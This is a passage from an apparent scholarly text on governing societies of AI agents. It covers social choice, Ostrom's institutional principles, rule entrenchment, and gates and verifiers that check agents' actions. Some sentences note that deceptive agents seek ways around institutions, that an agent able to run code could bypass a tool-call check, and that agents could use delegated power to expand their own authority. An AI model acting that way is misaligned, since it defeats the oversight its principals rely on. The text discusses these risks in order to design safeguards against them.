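Dworkin's criticism applies to a money auction for power or computing time. An operator who justifies such an auction on grounds of welfare must also assume that bids reflect how much people benefit, which is more plausible for five firms of similar size than for a mix of rich and poor households. The criticism does not refute the proof about welfare, which came two decades later and does not equate welfare with money.

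### Redistribution through taxes

A standard answer is that rules should maximise the total and taxes should correct its distribution. In *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) argue that redistributing income through a legal rule discourages work as much as an equivalent tax does, and also distorts the activity the rule regulates.

Suppose speeding fines rise with income, so that someone who earns $1,000 more pays $10 more in fines in an average year. This reduces the reward for work just as a 1% income tax would. It also makes rich people drive too cautiously for the danger, and poor people not cautiously enough. A government could instead charge everyone a fine that matches the danger and collect the 1% through the income tax. The incentive to work would be the same, and people would drive more sensibly. Kaplow and Shavell (1993) argue in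 *The Efficiency of the Legal System Versus the Income Tax* that an efficient rule and a suitably adjusted tax can make everyone better off.

That result depends on a government adjusting the tax. The legal scholar Zachary Liscow, whose argument the legal review site Jotwell summarises, points out that the tax system may fail to achieve the best distribution. Rules chosen only for efficiency can then leave society worse off overall. The rule maker therefore needs to know what the tax authority will do in practice, not just what an ideal one would do.

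An agent society has partial equivalents of a tax system. Principals usually pay taxes in their own countries, and governments can tax profits that agents earn. The argument applies fairly well if agents for households in one country share a grid. But a marketplace may have principals in many countries, and its operator can't change any country's taxes.

The operator could charge fees and pay rebates, as with the common fund in Montes and Sierra's simulated society. But a fee on trade discourages trade, and the operator sees what each principal buys, not what it earns. A rich firm that buys little looks poor, and a firm that trades under several names can pass as several small ones.

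Operators could also equalise purchasing power before trading starts. The First Things review *Sovereign Virtue* describes an auction of this kind that Dworkin later imagined. Everyone gets the same amount of artificial currency, and bidding continues in rounds until nobody would rather have what someone else bought. Equal credits would be easy to issue to agents, and a bid in credits would not depend on a principal's wealth. Operators would have to stop principals from registering twice and from selling credits for money. Equal credits would also disadvantage people with greater needs, because a household with a medical device has to spend more of its credits on power before it can buy anything else.

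An operator with none of these tools cannot assume that someone else will correct the distribution, so the rules may be its only way to protect the worst-off.

### Irreversible harm

The main argument for putting safety first is that every designer makes mistakes, so designers should first rule out those that cause irreversible harm. If a rule is wasteful or divides a resource unfairly, the designer can change it and often compensate the people who lost out. Some irreversible harms also remove the means of correcting other errors. In the simulated energy reserve, an unfair allocation could be corrected the next night, but a completely empty reserve would never refill, leaving nothing to divide fairly.

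An example with invented numbers shows how much irreversibility matters. A bold rule produces 10 points of benefit a month but has a 5% chance each month of a breakdown that wipes out the benefit. A cautious rule produces 8 points a month with no such risk.

| Expected benefit over five years | Bold rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| A breakdown costs one month's benefit | 570 | 480 |
| A breakdown is permanent | 181 | 480 |

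The bold rule is better if engineers can repair the pool within a month, and far worse if they can't. But a designer who cares only about efficiency would make the same choice, as long as the calculation covers all five years. The example shows that safety is valuable, but that alone doesn't justify giving it priority.

The case for priority is stronger when the estimates are unreliable. Perhaps nobody knows whether the monthly risk is 5% or 0.1%, and people who profit from the bold rule have a reason to prefer the lower estimate. At 0.1%, the bold rule would produce about 582 points even if a breakdown were permanent. A firm limit is harder to argue away than one term in a sum, and it leaves time to learn what the risk is.

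Taken literally, though, strict priority for safety gives absurd results. The operator of the server pool would have to reject equal shares, which have a total value of 80 and a 1% risk of overload, in favour of a rule with a total value of 10 and a 0.99% risk. In his discussion of strict priority, Rawls explains that an earlier principle must set definite requirements that people can fully meet, or the later principles will never come into play. "Keep the overload risk below 2%" is such a requirement, but "minimise risk" is not, because someone can nearly always reduce a risk a little further.

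Safety therefore needs a threshold, and setting it is a moral choice. So is deciding who bears the remaining risk, since two rules can have the same chance of a power cut but cut off different households. Caution can also cause irreversible harm, as when a system refuses power to someone on a ventilator to preserve the reserve.

Losses of privacy can also be irreversible, though engineers don't normally class them as safety problems. Nobody can recall a leaked medical record, and compensation does not make it private again. A designer who accepts the argument for avoiding irreversible harm therefore has a reason to protect some kinds of privacy just as firmly.

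### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that protecting even a minimal amount of personal liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle. The conflict can arise when just two people each have the final say over one personal matter and the system has to accept whatever preferences people hold.

An invented case with two agents has the same structure as the proof. A utility offers two neighbouring flats a single free energy monitor, and agents A and B respond for their principals, the residents. A's principal distrusts the device but thinks the neighbour, a worrier, would become obsessed with it, and would rather take it than let that happen. B's principal would like the monitor but thinks the neighbour wastes power and needs it more.

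| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's principal | nobody has it | flat A | flat B |
| B's principal | flat A | flat B | nobody has it |

Suppose that each household may decide whether to have the monitor in its own flat. There are then three comparisons:

- A's principal decides between flat A and nobody, and chooses nobody.
- B's principal decides between flat B and nobody, and chooses flat B.
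- Both principals prefer flat A to flat B, so the Pareto principle favours flat A.

Giving the monitor to neither flat beats giving it to flat A, giving it to flat B beats giving it to neither, and giving it to flat A beats giving it to flat B. Every outcome therefore violates either a household's right or a preference that both principals share. If the system respects both rights, flat B gets the monitor, although both principals would rather flat A had it.

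The designer could restrict agents to reporting what their principals want in their own flats. The system would then give the monitor to flat B without recording the shared preference for flat A. The designer should acknowledge that this puts liberty ahead of unanimous preference.

Alternatively, the principals could make a deal in which B's principal declines the monitor and A's principal accepts it. Both would be better off than with the monitor in flat B. But once B's principal has declined, A's principal would do best to switch the monitor off. The system could prevent this by locking the monitor on, which is easier with software than with most human agreements, but A's principal would then lose the right to change their mind. In the European Union, people who have consented to the use of their personal data may withdraw that consent at any time, so such a deal might not be enforceable.

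Agents from different builders may also describe the same events in different terms, but rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle in such cases. The science site Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung more recently extended the theorem to people who each conceptualise the options in their own way.

The paradox arises only when principals have preferences about other people's private choices, so it disappears if they care only about their own flats. It will be rare in a market for computing time, but more likely among neighbours or among competing firms that care what their rivals are allowed to know.

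### Moral and safety floors, with efficiency above them

These difficulties make a mixed order attractive, in which designers first require rules to respect a few basic liberties, give everyone a minimum and keep the worst risks below a limit, then choose the most efficient of the rules that remain. The arguments for justice and safety are strongest for serious losses, such as the loss of a person's liberty or of a reserve that can never refill. They give much less reason to sacrifice a large benefit for slightly more fairness or slightly less risk, so choosing by total benefit is easier to defend once rules have dealt with the serious losses.

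Rawls considers similar views, which he calls *mixed conceptions*. One of them secures equal liberties and fair opportunity, then maximises average welfare subject to a social minimum. He admits that such views are much harder to argue against than a theory that considers welfare alone, and says they have great practical value. In the preface to the revised edition, he says that the case for his own alternative, the difference principle, is less evident than the case for equal liberties.

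Rawls's main objection to a mixed view is that it does not explain how to set the minimum. In the server pool, raising the floor for the worst-off firm from 12 points to 15 lowers total value by 10 points. An operator who stays at 12 might explain that 3 more points for that firm are not worth the loss. But then the floor is only the result of weighing the firm's gain against the loss in total value. Under the difference principle, the operator would choose equal shares, since they do the most for the worst-off firm. Rawls suspects that some people who set a minimum by intuition are following that principle without realising it.

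The objection that floors are disguised compromises is weaker when something outside the trade-off determines the floor's level. A ventilator needs a known amount of power each night, and a marketplace either holds a hearing or does not. A share of computing time has no such natural minimum, so a floor on it is more likely to be a disguised compromise. Designers can reasonably use floors for needs and procedures they can define before they know the trade-offs, and weigh the rest openly.

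Even a well-founded minimum needs a rule for shortages. If two homes each need 1.5 kWh for medical equipment and only 2 kWh are left, the system can't meet the minimum for both, and the designer again has to decide which home comes first.

If the total value of the server pool doubles, a floor of 12 points still prevents the same hardship, but the smallest firm may fall far behind the others. A floor defined as a share of the average would rise with the total, but it would commit the operator to limiting inequality as well as hardship. The choice depends on the floor's purpose, and people who agreed on 12 points may never have agreed on what the floor was for.

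## Whose values count and who may change the rules

A society that adopts a few moral and safety floors still has to decide what they should be, and its members may disagree. The obvious solution is to vote. Suppose the homes that share an energy reserve fall into three equal groups and must choose one of three rules. An equal nightly cap puts fairness first, free trade in energy puts liberty first, and a ban on drawing the reserve below half puts safety first.

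| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | fairness | liberty | safety |
| Group 2 | liberty | safety | fairness |
| Group 3 | safety | fairness | liberty |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer the fairness rule to the liberty rule. Groups 1 and 2 prefer liberty to safety, and groups 2 and 3 prefer safety to fairness. Whichever rule is in force, two thirds of the homes would vote to replace it with one of the other two. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

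Anyone who controls the order of the votes can decide the outcome. If the homes first choose between fairness and liberty, fairness wins and then loses to safety. If they first choose between liberty and safety, liberty wins and then loses to fairness. Cycles could also cause more trouble among agents than among people. A human assembly seldom has time to reopen a question repeatedly, but agents that can call a vote at any moment might change the rule every few seconds, each time with a two-thirds majority.

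### Arrow's theorem

Changing the voting method does not fully solve the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered every method of turning individual rankings into a collective one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that seem reasonable for such a method:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
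- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. A points system avoids cycles but violates the last condition. Suppose each of five homes gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and none to its last. Three homes rank fairness first, liberty second and safety last, while the other two rank liberty first, fairness second and safety last. Fairness wins by 8 points to 7. If the two homes pretend to rank fairness last, fairness drops to 6 points and liberty wins with 7, although no home has changed its order of fairness and liberty. An agent that can predict the other votes would find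 this trick easily.

The theorem is less restrictive when people's preferences follow a pattern. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which applies the theory to rankings of AI models, discusses several patterns that rule out majority cycles. The best known is *single-peaked* preferences, where the options lie along a line and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. If the homes vote on a cap of 2, 2.5 or 3 kWh, a home that wants 2 will probably prefer 2.5 to 3, and hardly anyone will put 2.5 last. Majority voting then selects the middle voter's favourite. In the cycle above, by contrast, each rule is some group's last choice.

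Designers can therefore make voting cycles less likely by asking members to vote on one number at a time instead of asking whether fairness matters more than safety, though someone still has to choose the questions. Arrow's framework also leaves out how strongly people feel. Collecting the strength of preferences is another way to avoid his impossibility result, but it requires a common scale and gives agents a reason to exaggerate.

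### Living with disagreement

A different response is to stop looking for values that everyone shares. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) argues that societies function despite deep disagreement because they have ways of resolving conflicts, such as courts, legislatures and everyday norms. Members of opposing parties can pass laws together without agreeing on values, as long as they follow the legislature's procedures. People also accept rulings they dislike if they regard the judge as legitimate.

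*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI alignment often wrongly assumes that rational people with enough time and information would converge on the same values. As evidence, it cites studies in which disagreements persisted despite more education and information. Even people who all value fairness may mean different things by it, such as equal shares, shares according to need or rewards for effort.

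They propose four design principles: AI systems should know the context they operate in, communities should be able to adapt the norms, the systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval, and authority should be spread over several overlapping bodies. Under these principles, one apartment building might share its reserve equally while another serves medical needs first. Neither would have to convince the other; they would need only a procedure for settling disputes over the cable that connects them.

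The main objection is that a local norm can be both stable and unjust. Leibo and colleagues accept this in the 2024 paper, citing slavery as a practice people once considered appropriate. Agents could settle on bad norms without anyone proposing them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) distinguishes norms that a designer writes from norms that emerge as agents imitate and sanction one another, and warns that emergent norms can become entrenched or shut out agents that do not conform. For example, if landlords' agents learned from one another to reject applicants with short credit histories, the norm might harm people outside the system without causing any conflict among the agents.

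Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that designers may need to build in constraints against oppressive practices even where a society widely supports them. Leibo and colleagues also want communities to respect broader limits, and they expect the provider of a base model to maintain basic safeguards. However, they defend such limits as practical tools for coexistence, while Gabriel starts from the idea that people are free and equal. This difference matters when the victims are too few or too weak to cause unrest, because the aim of preventing conflict then gives designers little reason to protect them, even though the victims' equal standing is still a reason to do so.

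Leibo and colleagues could answer that nobody can reliably identify universal values from inside one culture, because people feel as strongly about their local customs as they do about universal values. This is a good reason for a designer not to rely on personal conviction. It is a weaker objection to comparing cultures, as Gabriel does in pointing to support for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

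### Fair procedures for choosing values

Gabriel thinks even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else and would have to impose it. The task is therefore to find a fair way to choose principles while people still disagree. Gabriel considers three approaches.

One approach is to look for an *overlapping consensus*, meaning principles that people support for different reasons. Human rights are the leading candidate, but the most widely accepted rights mainly forbid certain harms and leave many choices open. For example, they would stop a designer from cutting off power to a ventilator but would not determine how to share the remaining power. Published AI principles are another possible source. A survey of 84 documents found growing agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but these words had different meanings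 in different documents. Companies had also written the largest share of the documents, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia were underrepresented.

Another approach applies to AI Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose rules without knowing their own position in society. Gabriel expects that such people would demand safety and probably some human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. The exercise helps a designer notice rules that only a powerful member would choose. But it does not produce an actual agreement, and the designer may imagine people whose opinions resemble their own.

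The remaining approach is to combine people's real opinions through voting or public discussion, which raises Arrow's problem again. None of the three approaches works alone, but a designer can use each to check the others. The designer could use widely accepted rights to exclude some rules, ask whether members would accept the rest if they didn't know their own position, and put the rules that pass both tests to a vote.

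Gabriel and Keeling add in *A Matter of Principle* that the way an AI system operates must be justifiable to the people it affects, and that principles from fair processes can meet this standard. Collecting opinions may not be enough. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and training on a written list of principles all fail to give a system political legitimacy when reasonable people disagree about its outputs. A marketplace operator who surveys members and then writes the rules alone has the same problem, because the members supplied information but gained no power over the decision.

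### Ostrom's levels and principles

Power over the rules can itself be divided into levels. Ostrom distinguished three, which apply to the energy reserve as follows:

- *Operational rules* govern daily conduct, such as how much each home may draw.
- *Collective-choice rules* govern how members change the operational rules, for example by a monthly majority vote on the cap.
- *Constitutional rules* determine who may vote and how members can change the voting procedure.

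Higher rules are usually harder to change, so members can adjust the cap often and still know how the next decision will be made. Ostrom also identified eight principles that distinguished lasting institutions from those that failed. The examples on the right are invented.

| Principle | Example for the energy reserve |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A register lists the homes that may draw |
| Rules that fit local conditions | The cap falls when the refill slows |
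| A say for those whom the rules affect | Homes vote on the cap |
| Accountable monitoring | Members appoint someone to check the meters |
| Graduated sanctions | A first overdraw brings only a warning |
| Fast, cheap dispute resolution | A home can contest a reading the same day |
| No outside challenge to self-government | The utility accepts the homes' right to run the reserve |
| Nested institutions | Each building has its own rules within a district scheme |

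Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, turned six of these principles into rules that software can execute. They consider resources that arrive from outside, such as water in a reservoir, and resources that the agents must supply themselves. In the latter case, each of *n* agents decides what part of one unit to contribute, and its payoff is

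payoff = (*α*/*n*) × total contributions + *β* × (1 − own contribution)

where *α* is greater than *β* but *α*/*n* is smaller than *β*. With four agents, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, contributing a unit returns only 0.5 to the contributor, who could have kept 1. Everyone gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but an agent that contributes nothing while the others contribute everything gets 2.5. An institution for such a resource therefore needs rules about giving as well as taking.

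Pitt and colleagues wrote the rules in the Event Calculus, a logical language for stating which events make a fact start or stop being true. For example, under a simplified rule, the winning allocation method might take effect when the chair announces the result of a valid vote. The software checks which agent is chair, so an announcement by any other agent changes nothing. Because the allocation method is a recorded fact, agents can replace it while the system runs, and a higher-level rule can specify who may vote on it.

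In simulations by Pitt and colleagues, Ostrom's principles helped institutions last longer and keep their members. The results can also help designers decide how many resources to devote to running an institution, including monitoring, given how its members tend to behave. The researchers conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting electronic institutions of this kind. That is a strong conclusion to draw from simulations, since other agents might behave differently and institutions designed differently might also last. The experiments are better evidence that designers can program the principles and that doing so can help.

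Endurance is also a limited goal. Pitt and colleagues rank it above an optimal distribution, which is sensible when a clever allocation would empty the reserve. But a cartel of pricing agents could also satisfy most of Ostrom's principles by having a clear membership, voting on prices, monitoring its members and punishing discounts with graduated penalties. The principle that affected people should have a say prevents this only if "affected" includes the customers. A designer has to decide whether to include them at the constitutional level, before the members start voting.

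### When to entrench a rule

An *entrenched* rule is harder to amend than ordinary rules. Entrenchment can stop a voting cycle. If all three groups of homes had to agree to change the rule, no proposal would succeed, because only two groups support each one. However, whichever rule came first would then stay in force, even though two thirds of the homes preferred a particular alternative.

In 1962 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed choosing how much agreement a change requires by minimising the sum of two expected costs. *External costs* are the harm people suffer from decisions made without their agreement, and *decision-making costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement. The table applies this to five firms that share a server pool. Its numbers are invented, and it assumes that a minor decision does a quarter as much harm as a major one.

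| Firms that must agree | External cost, major decision | Decision-making cost | Total, major decision | Total, minor decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1 | 81 | 21 |
| 2 | 48 | 3 | 51 | 15 |
| 3 | 28 | 7 | 35 | **14** |
| 4 | 12 | 14 | **26** | 17 |
| 5 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A simple majority is best for minor decisions, while major ones should need the agreement of four firms. If fast negotiation between agents cut every decision-making cost to a fifth, unanimity would be the best rule for major decisions, with a total cost of 6. Even then, one firm could withhold its agreement until the others paid for it.

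Unanimity has no external cost in the table because all five firms are present, but it does not protect customers, future members or anyone else without a vote. Ghoroghi adapts the criterion to cover such people and situations where nobody can agree on probabilities. In this version, a rule should be entrenched when the worst-case external cost of letting the present parties amend it exceeds the worst-case cost of rigidity and delay. That external cost typically falls on absent or future people. The worst case is the highest expected cost under any forecast the designer considers plausible.

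Suppose a rule keeps a fifth of the power reserve untouched. If the present households could repeal it, they might empty the reserve and leave future residents with a loss of 1,000 points. Forecasts put the chance of this at 1% to 10%, with a best guess of 2%. If the rule is entrenched, the households might be unable to use the stored power in a severe winter, which would mean a loss of 200 points. Forecasts put the chance of that at 5% to 20%, with a best guess of 15%.

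| | Cost of leaving the rule open | Cost of entrenching it |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 20 | 30 |
| Worst case | 100 | 40 |

The homes should be free to repeal the rule if we rely on the best guesses, but should entrench it if we use Ghoroghi's criterion. The choice of forecasts therefore matters a great deal, and someone who wants to entrench a favourite rule can include an extreme forecast of what would happen without it. The designer should publish the range of forecasts and apply the same care to both columns. The estimated harm from entrenchment must also include the possibility that the rule is a mistake.

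Such mistakes are harder to correct when agents change faster than the rules that govern them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can change an AI system in days, while institutions and laws take months or years to adapt. Agents may therefore exploit a loophole in an entrenched rule long before anyone can amend it. Designers can reduce this risk by entrenching only the limit and leaving the means of meeting it open to ordinary change. In Ghoroghi's building example, a tenant's agent may relax the normal temperature limit by up to one degree, but changing the absolute ceiling requires notice, the consent of every class of party and a person's approval.

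### Agents as rule-makers

That example gives an agent a small part in making rules, but larger roles are becoming a practical question. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) studies OpenClaw, a system of independently run agents that interact over the internet, and Moltbook, a social network where more than 770,000 agents have registered. Ruan uses the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of social order to derive sixteen kinds of institution that such a society needs, including a legislative one. In this design, human values constrain the governing rules, which in turn constrain what agents may do in the economy. Agents could therefore help write rules without the final say over the values behind them.

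Ruan divided the sixteen institutions into 64 functions and found public evidence that OpenClaw had at most 19% of them. The result depends on Parsons's theory, and a society might manage well without some of these functions. More seriously, as Ruan acknowledges, the theory assumes that societies tend towards integration, whereas deceptive agents will look for ways around any institution. Ruan replies that the list of functions specifies what to build and does not predict that agents will cooperate. A legislature for agents would therefore have to work even if some of its members were trying to corrupt it.

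Giving each agent one vote would fail this test, because a principal could win by registering thousands of agents. Even without fraud, the number of accounts is a poor measure of how many people have an interest in the outcome. Only about 12% of Moltbook's registered agents were active in the period Ruan discusses. One vote per verified principal is safer, though it still treats a household and a multinational company alike. It also does not ensure independent judgement. If most principals use the same commercial model, a flaw in that model could decide the vote, and the company that trains it could gain influence over rules it cannot vote on.

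Pitt and colleagues give the best reason for letting agents vote anyway. Decisions in systems such as power grids and communication networks can be too fast, frequent and complicated for a human operator to make. But Trivedi and colleagues argue that coordination depends on legitimacy, and that people who lose meaningful control over important decisions may resist the system or leave it.

Ostrom's levels suggest a way to divide rule-making between agents and people. Agents can propose and vote on operational rules, within their principals' instructions and limits that they cannot change. They can also propose changes to higher-level rules, since even a biased agent may make a useful proposal. People should vote on the constitutional rules, including how much authority agents have. Otherwise agents could use a small delegated power to give themselves a larger one. A public record of votes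 would let principals check whether their agents had followed instructions, but it would also reveal some of the principals' preferences to competitors.

### One rule-maker or many

Leibo and colleagues want users, application developers, platforms and regulators to share authority, each with a defined role. Such *polycentric* governance draws on local members' better knowledge of their own needs, keeps a failed experiment in one building from affecting the whole city, and prevents anyone from taking over every rule by capturing a single office. Research on human institutions also supports some local control. Large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world challenge the assumption that governments always manage shared resources better than the people who use them.

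Local rule-makers can also create problems for one another. If ten buildings draw from the same district reserve and each sets its own limit, they face the same social dilemma as the four agents that drained their supply. Marketplaces competing for agents may weaken their rules, and a banned agent can move to the marketplace with the weakest checks. Gabriel adds that advanced AI may resemble the internet, whose basic protocols shape its use everywhere despite local rules. Many communities may customise the same model without being able to change the assumptions built into it.

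A central rule-maker can set one limit for the whole reserve and recognise a banned agent wherever it goes. But its mistakes affect everyone, and there may be no neighbouring system where people can see a different rule working better. It is more sensible to give each decision to the smallest body that includes everyone who bears its main burdens. The district would set the total that all buildings may draw, each building would divide its share among households, and each household would decide what to run. Some of the people who bear the burdens, such as a cartel's customers, may have no agent in the system. A regulator or another representative would then need a place in the body that decides.

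Overlapping bodies will still issue conflicting rules. An agent that trades in two marketplaces can satisfy two different spending limits by obeying the lower one, but it cannot comply with both marketplaces if one requires it to publish its bids and the other requires it to keep them secret. The marketplaces need to agree on a rule for which of them has authority over a given transaction. If either could change that rule alone, it could extend its own authority and reduce the other's, so the rule is a strong candidate for entrenchment.

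## Preventing violations or punishing them

A designer can enforce each norm through regimentation, which prevents violations, or sanctioning, which penalizes them afterwards. Most systems need some of both. The electronic institutions of the 2000s relied mainly on regimentation.

### How an electronic institution runs

An early example came from the daily fish auction in the Catalan port of Blanes, which Noriega (2007) describes in *Regulating Virtual Interactions*. An auctioneer calls out falling prices for each box of fish until a buyer says "mine". The auction house admits only buyers with enough credit and hands over the fish after they have paid. Researchers rebuilt this auction in software but had to adapt some details. For instance, two agents with the same buying strategy may keep bidding at the same instant, so the software needs a rule for breaking ties.

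The designer of an electronic institution specifies four things:

- *Roles*, such as buyer, seller and auctioneer. The rules apply to roles, so they work for agents that the designer has never seen.
- *Scenes*, which are separate activities such as admission, bidding and payment. Each scene is a diagram of states joined by arrows. An arrow is labelled with a message that an agent in a certain role may send at that point, or with a time limit.
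- *Paths between scenes*. A buyer can go from admission to the auction room, for example, but cannot leave the building with unpaid debts.
- *Obligations* that follow from messages, such as having to pay after accepting an offer.

*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) presents middleware (software through which the agents communicate) that can run any institution specified in this way. The middleware gives each agent it admits a *governor*, a program that handles all the agent's messages. The governor passes each message to the manager of the scene, which checks it against the diagram and what has happened so far. If the message is allowed, the other agents receive it and the scene moves to its next state. Otherwise, nobody receives it, and the governor sends back the reason. In a trial market, a buyer called BIGWire tried to order 0 units at 18 euros, and the scene manager rejected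 the order. The rules are stored in a file, so an operator can change them by loading a new one.

A governor can block a message but cannot make an agent do something. Fornara and Balke-Visser, in Villata, note that designers may have to use sanctions to enforce some duties, such as paying for a product on delivery. Designers can also turn a duty to act later into a condition for taking part. The Blanes auction does this by checking credit before anyone bids. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2006), in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, suggest a deposit from which the institution can pay an agent's bills and fines.

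Developers now build similar gates for language-model agents. The gate checks each *tool call*, an agent's request to run other software, for instance to make a payment. *Think Before You Act* (2026) lists several such systems, some of which turn a company's written policies into executable checks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents one whose decisions can depend on what happened earlier at another agent. A gate that checks only one agent's calls would miss those earlier events.

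In AMELI, an agent can reach the institution only through its governor, but today's agents may have other routes. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent able to write and run code could call a tool directly and bypass the check. A rule is therefore regimented only if every route to the action passes through the check.

### Unreliable agents behind a reliable gate

Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested how well a gate protects a system when its agents go wrong. They simulated a mining settlement in which a central ledger checks every attempted act against the state of the world, then accepts it or refuses it with a reason. In one experiment, they gave the inhabitants a false statement. Inhabitants set to trust its source made 5,455 attempts based on it, and the ledger refused them all.

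The gate protected the settlement's records but not its productivity, because trusting agents wasted about 900 actions per run. These simple agents could not use the reasons they received. A language model put in their place backed off from contested work in a situation where the simple agents had retried about 41 times. Explanations therefore help only if agents can act on them. The experiment covers one simulated world, and none of the agents tried to get around the ledger, so it is weaker evidence about agents that are both capable and hostile.

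Blocking forbidden actions can also help agents complete their tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes tasks in which a forbidden action silently corrupts the data, so the agent can no longer finish. Blocking that action improved both safety and the success rate.

### Choosing for each norm

Grossi and his co-authors give two reasons for leaving some violations possible. One is that prevention can make ordinary activity too cumbersome. A postal service could rule out damaged deliveries by making the courier wait while each customer checks the parcel's contents, but deliveries would become slow and customers would always have to be at home. It is easier to compensate the few who receive something broken.

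The other reason to punish violations rather than prevent them is that allowing violations can be useful. A chess program that rejects illegal moves leaves players no way to cheat. If a flawless referee punishes illegal moves instead, a player can still make one to distract the opponent, but players can also earn a reputation for keeping the rules. A tournament could then admit only players with a good record. Under full regimentation, where violations are impossible, everyone has a perfect record, so nobody can use it to judge whom to trust elsewhere.

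Sanctioning requires additional rules, because people or programs have to look for violations and respond to them. These enforcers may fail to do their jobs, and may need supervision themselves. Grossi and colleagues expect one level of enforcement to be enough when the designer programs the enforcers, but not necessarily when an institution hires outside agents as enforcers.

*Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, 2007) proposes extending AMELI to handle norms that agents can break. Each norm comes with a test for violations, a way to detect them, a sanction and a *repair*, which is a list of actions that restore the system afterwards. If nobody can think of a repair, as with a leaked medical record, the designer has a strong reason to prevent the violation rather than rely on punishing it.

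The choice between prevention and punishment also depends on who is harmed. Two firms can agree on compensation for late delivery and include the risk in the price, but customers who pay more because sellers collude, or residents who lose power because of other people's trades, have made no such agreement. Prevention is more valuable to them than a fine, particularly if the fine goes to the institution.

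Prevention also needs a check that is fast and accurate enough. A payment system can compare a purchase with a spending limit almost instantly and with near certainty. It can't detect collusion between sellers from a single price, because the evidence may take weeks to build up. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) notes that regimenting all actions is often difficult or impossible. When the harm is severe and the check is poor, the designer may have to add a safety margin, ask a person to decide, or prohibit a wider class of actions that is easier to recognise.

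### An office building on a hot afternoon

Ghoroghi applies these considerations to an imaginary office building. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tried the design in a real building.

At 13:20 on a summer day, an agent for the electricity grid asks a building to cut its power use by 120 kilowatts (kW) between 14:00 and 16:00 in return for payment. The building's operator has an agent that can reduce the cooling, and another agent represents the tenants. These two agents have 60 seconds to commit. No command reaches the cooling equipment unless it passes a *verifier*, a program separate from the agents that predicts the temperature in each part of the building. A detailed simulation would take too long, so the verifier uses a simplified model. Its stated margin of error is ±1.2 degrees Celsius, with 95% confidence.

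| Rule | Limit | How the system applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort band | 21 to 26 degrees, or up to 27 with the tenant agent's consent | Blocks the plan if the central prediction is outside the band |
| Comfort ceiling | 28 degrees wherever people are present | Blocks the plan if the prediction plus the margin is above the ceiling |
| Equipment and peak power | The manufacturer's and the grid connection's limits | Blocks the plan if the prediction with its margin exceeds a limit |
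| Carbon emissions | An allowance for the whole period | Audits meter readings afterwards |

The tenant agent agrees to the extra degree. The operator's agent then proposes to cut 150 kW, more than the grid asked for, because the payment rises with the reduction. Four seconds later the verifier rejects the plan. Its reply lists both violations, the margin it applied and the period when the ceiling is at risk, from about 15:10 to 16:00. The operator's agent uses this to write a gentler plan, which pre-cools the building from 13:30 and restores normal cooling gradually until 18:00. The verifier accepts it 47 seconds after the original request.

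| | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in power use | 150 kW | 120 kW |
| Highest predicted temperature | 27.5 | 26.7 |
| The same with the margin added | 28.7 | 27.9 |
| Relaxed band (27) | fails | passes |
| Ceiling (28) | fails | passes |

The two temperature rules differ in whom they protect. The operator and the tenants negotiate the band, and can agree on a price that allows for prediction errors. The ceiling protects everyone in the building, including people who tolerate heat badly and have no part in the negotiation. Ghoroghi therefore applies the ceiling to the pessimistic end of the prediction. Doing the same for the band would shrink the permitted range of predictions from 21–27 degrees to 22.2–25.8 and remove most of the flexibility the operator wants to sell.

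If the model's errors follow a bell curve, the hottest rooms have roughly a 30% chance of exceeding 27 degrees at the predicted peak under the revised plan. Their chance of exceeding 28 degrees is less than 2%, compared with about 20% under the first plan.

With the margin, the ceiling excludes any prediction above 26.8 degrees, so it is also slightly stricter than the relaxed band. Ghoroghi says that real models of this kind often have larger margins. With a margin of 2 degrees, the ceiling would exclude every prediction above 26, and the tenant agent's power to allow an extra degree would have no effect. A less accurate model therefore leaves the parties less room to bargain.

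Carbon emissions don't meet most of the conditions for blocking. One afternoon's emissions add little to the total, and the operator can make up for them later in the period. The verifier also can't predict well whether moving some of the cooling to earlier and later hours will raise or lower emissions, because that depends on how much power the building uses and how clean the grid's supply is at those times. The system therefore waits for the meter readings. An operator who repeatedly exceeds the allowance loses reputation and may eventually be excluded.

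### Emergencies

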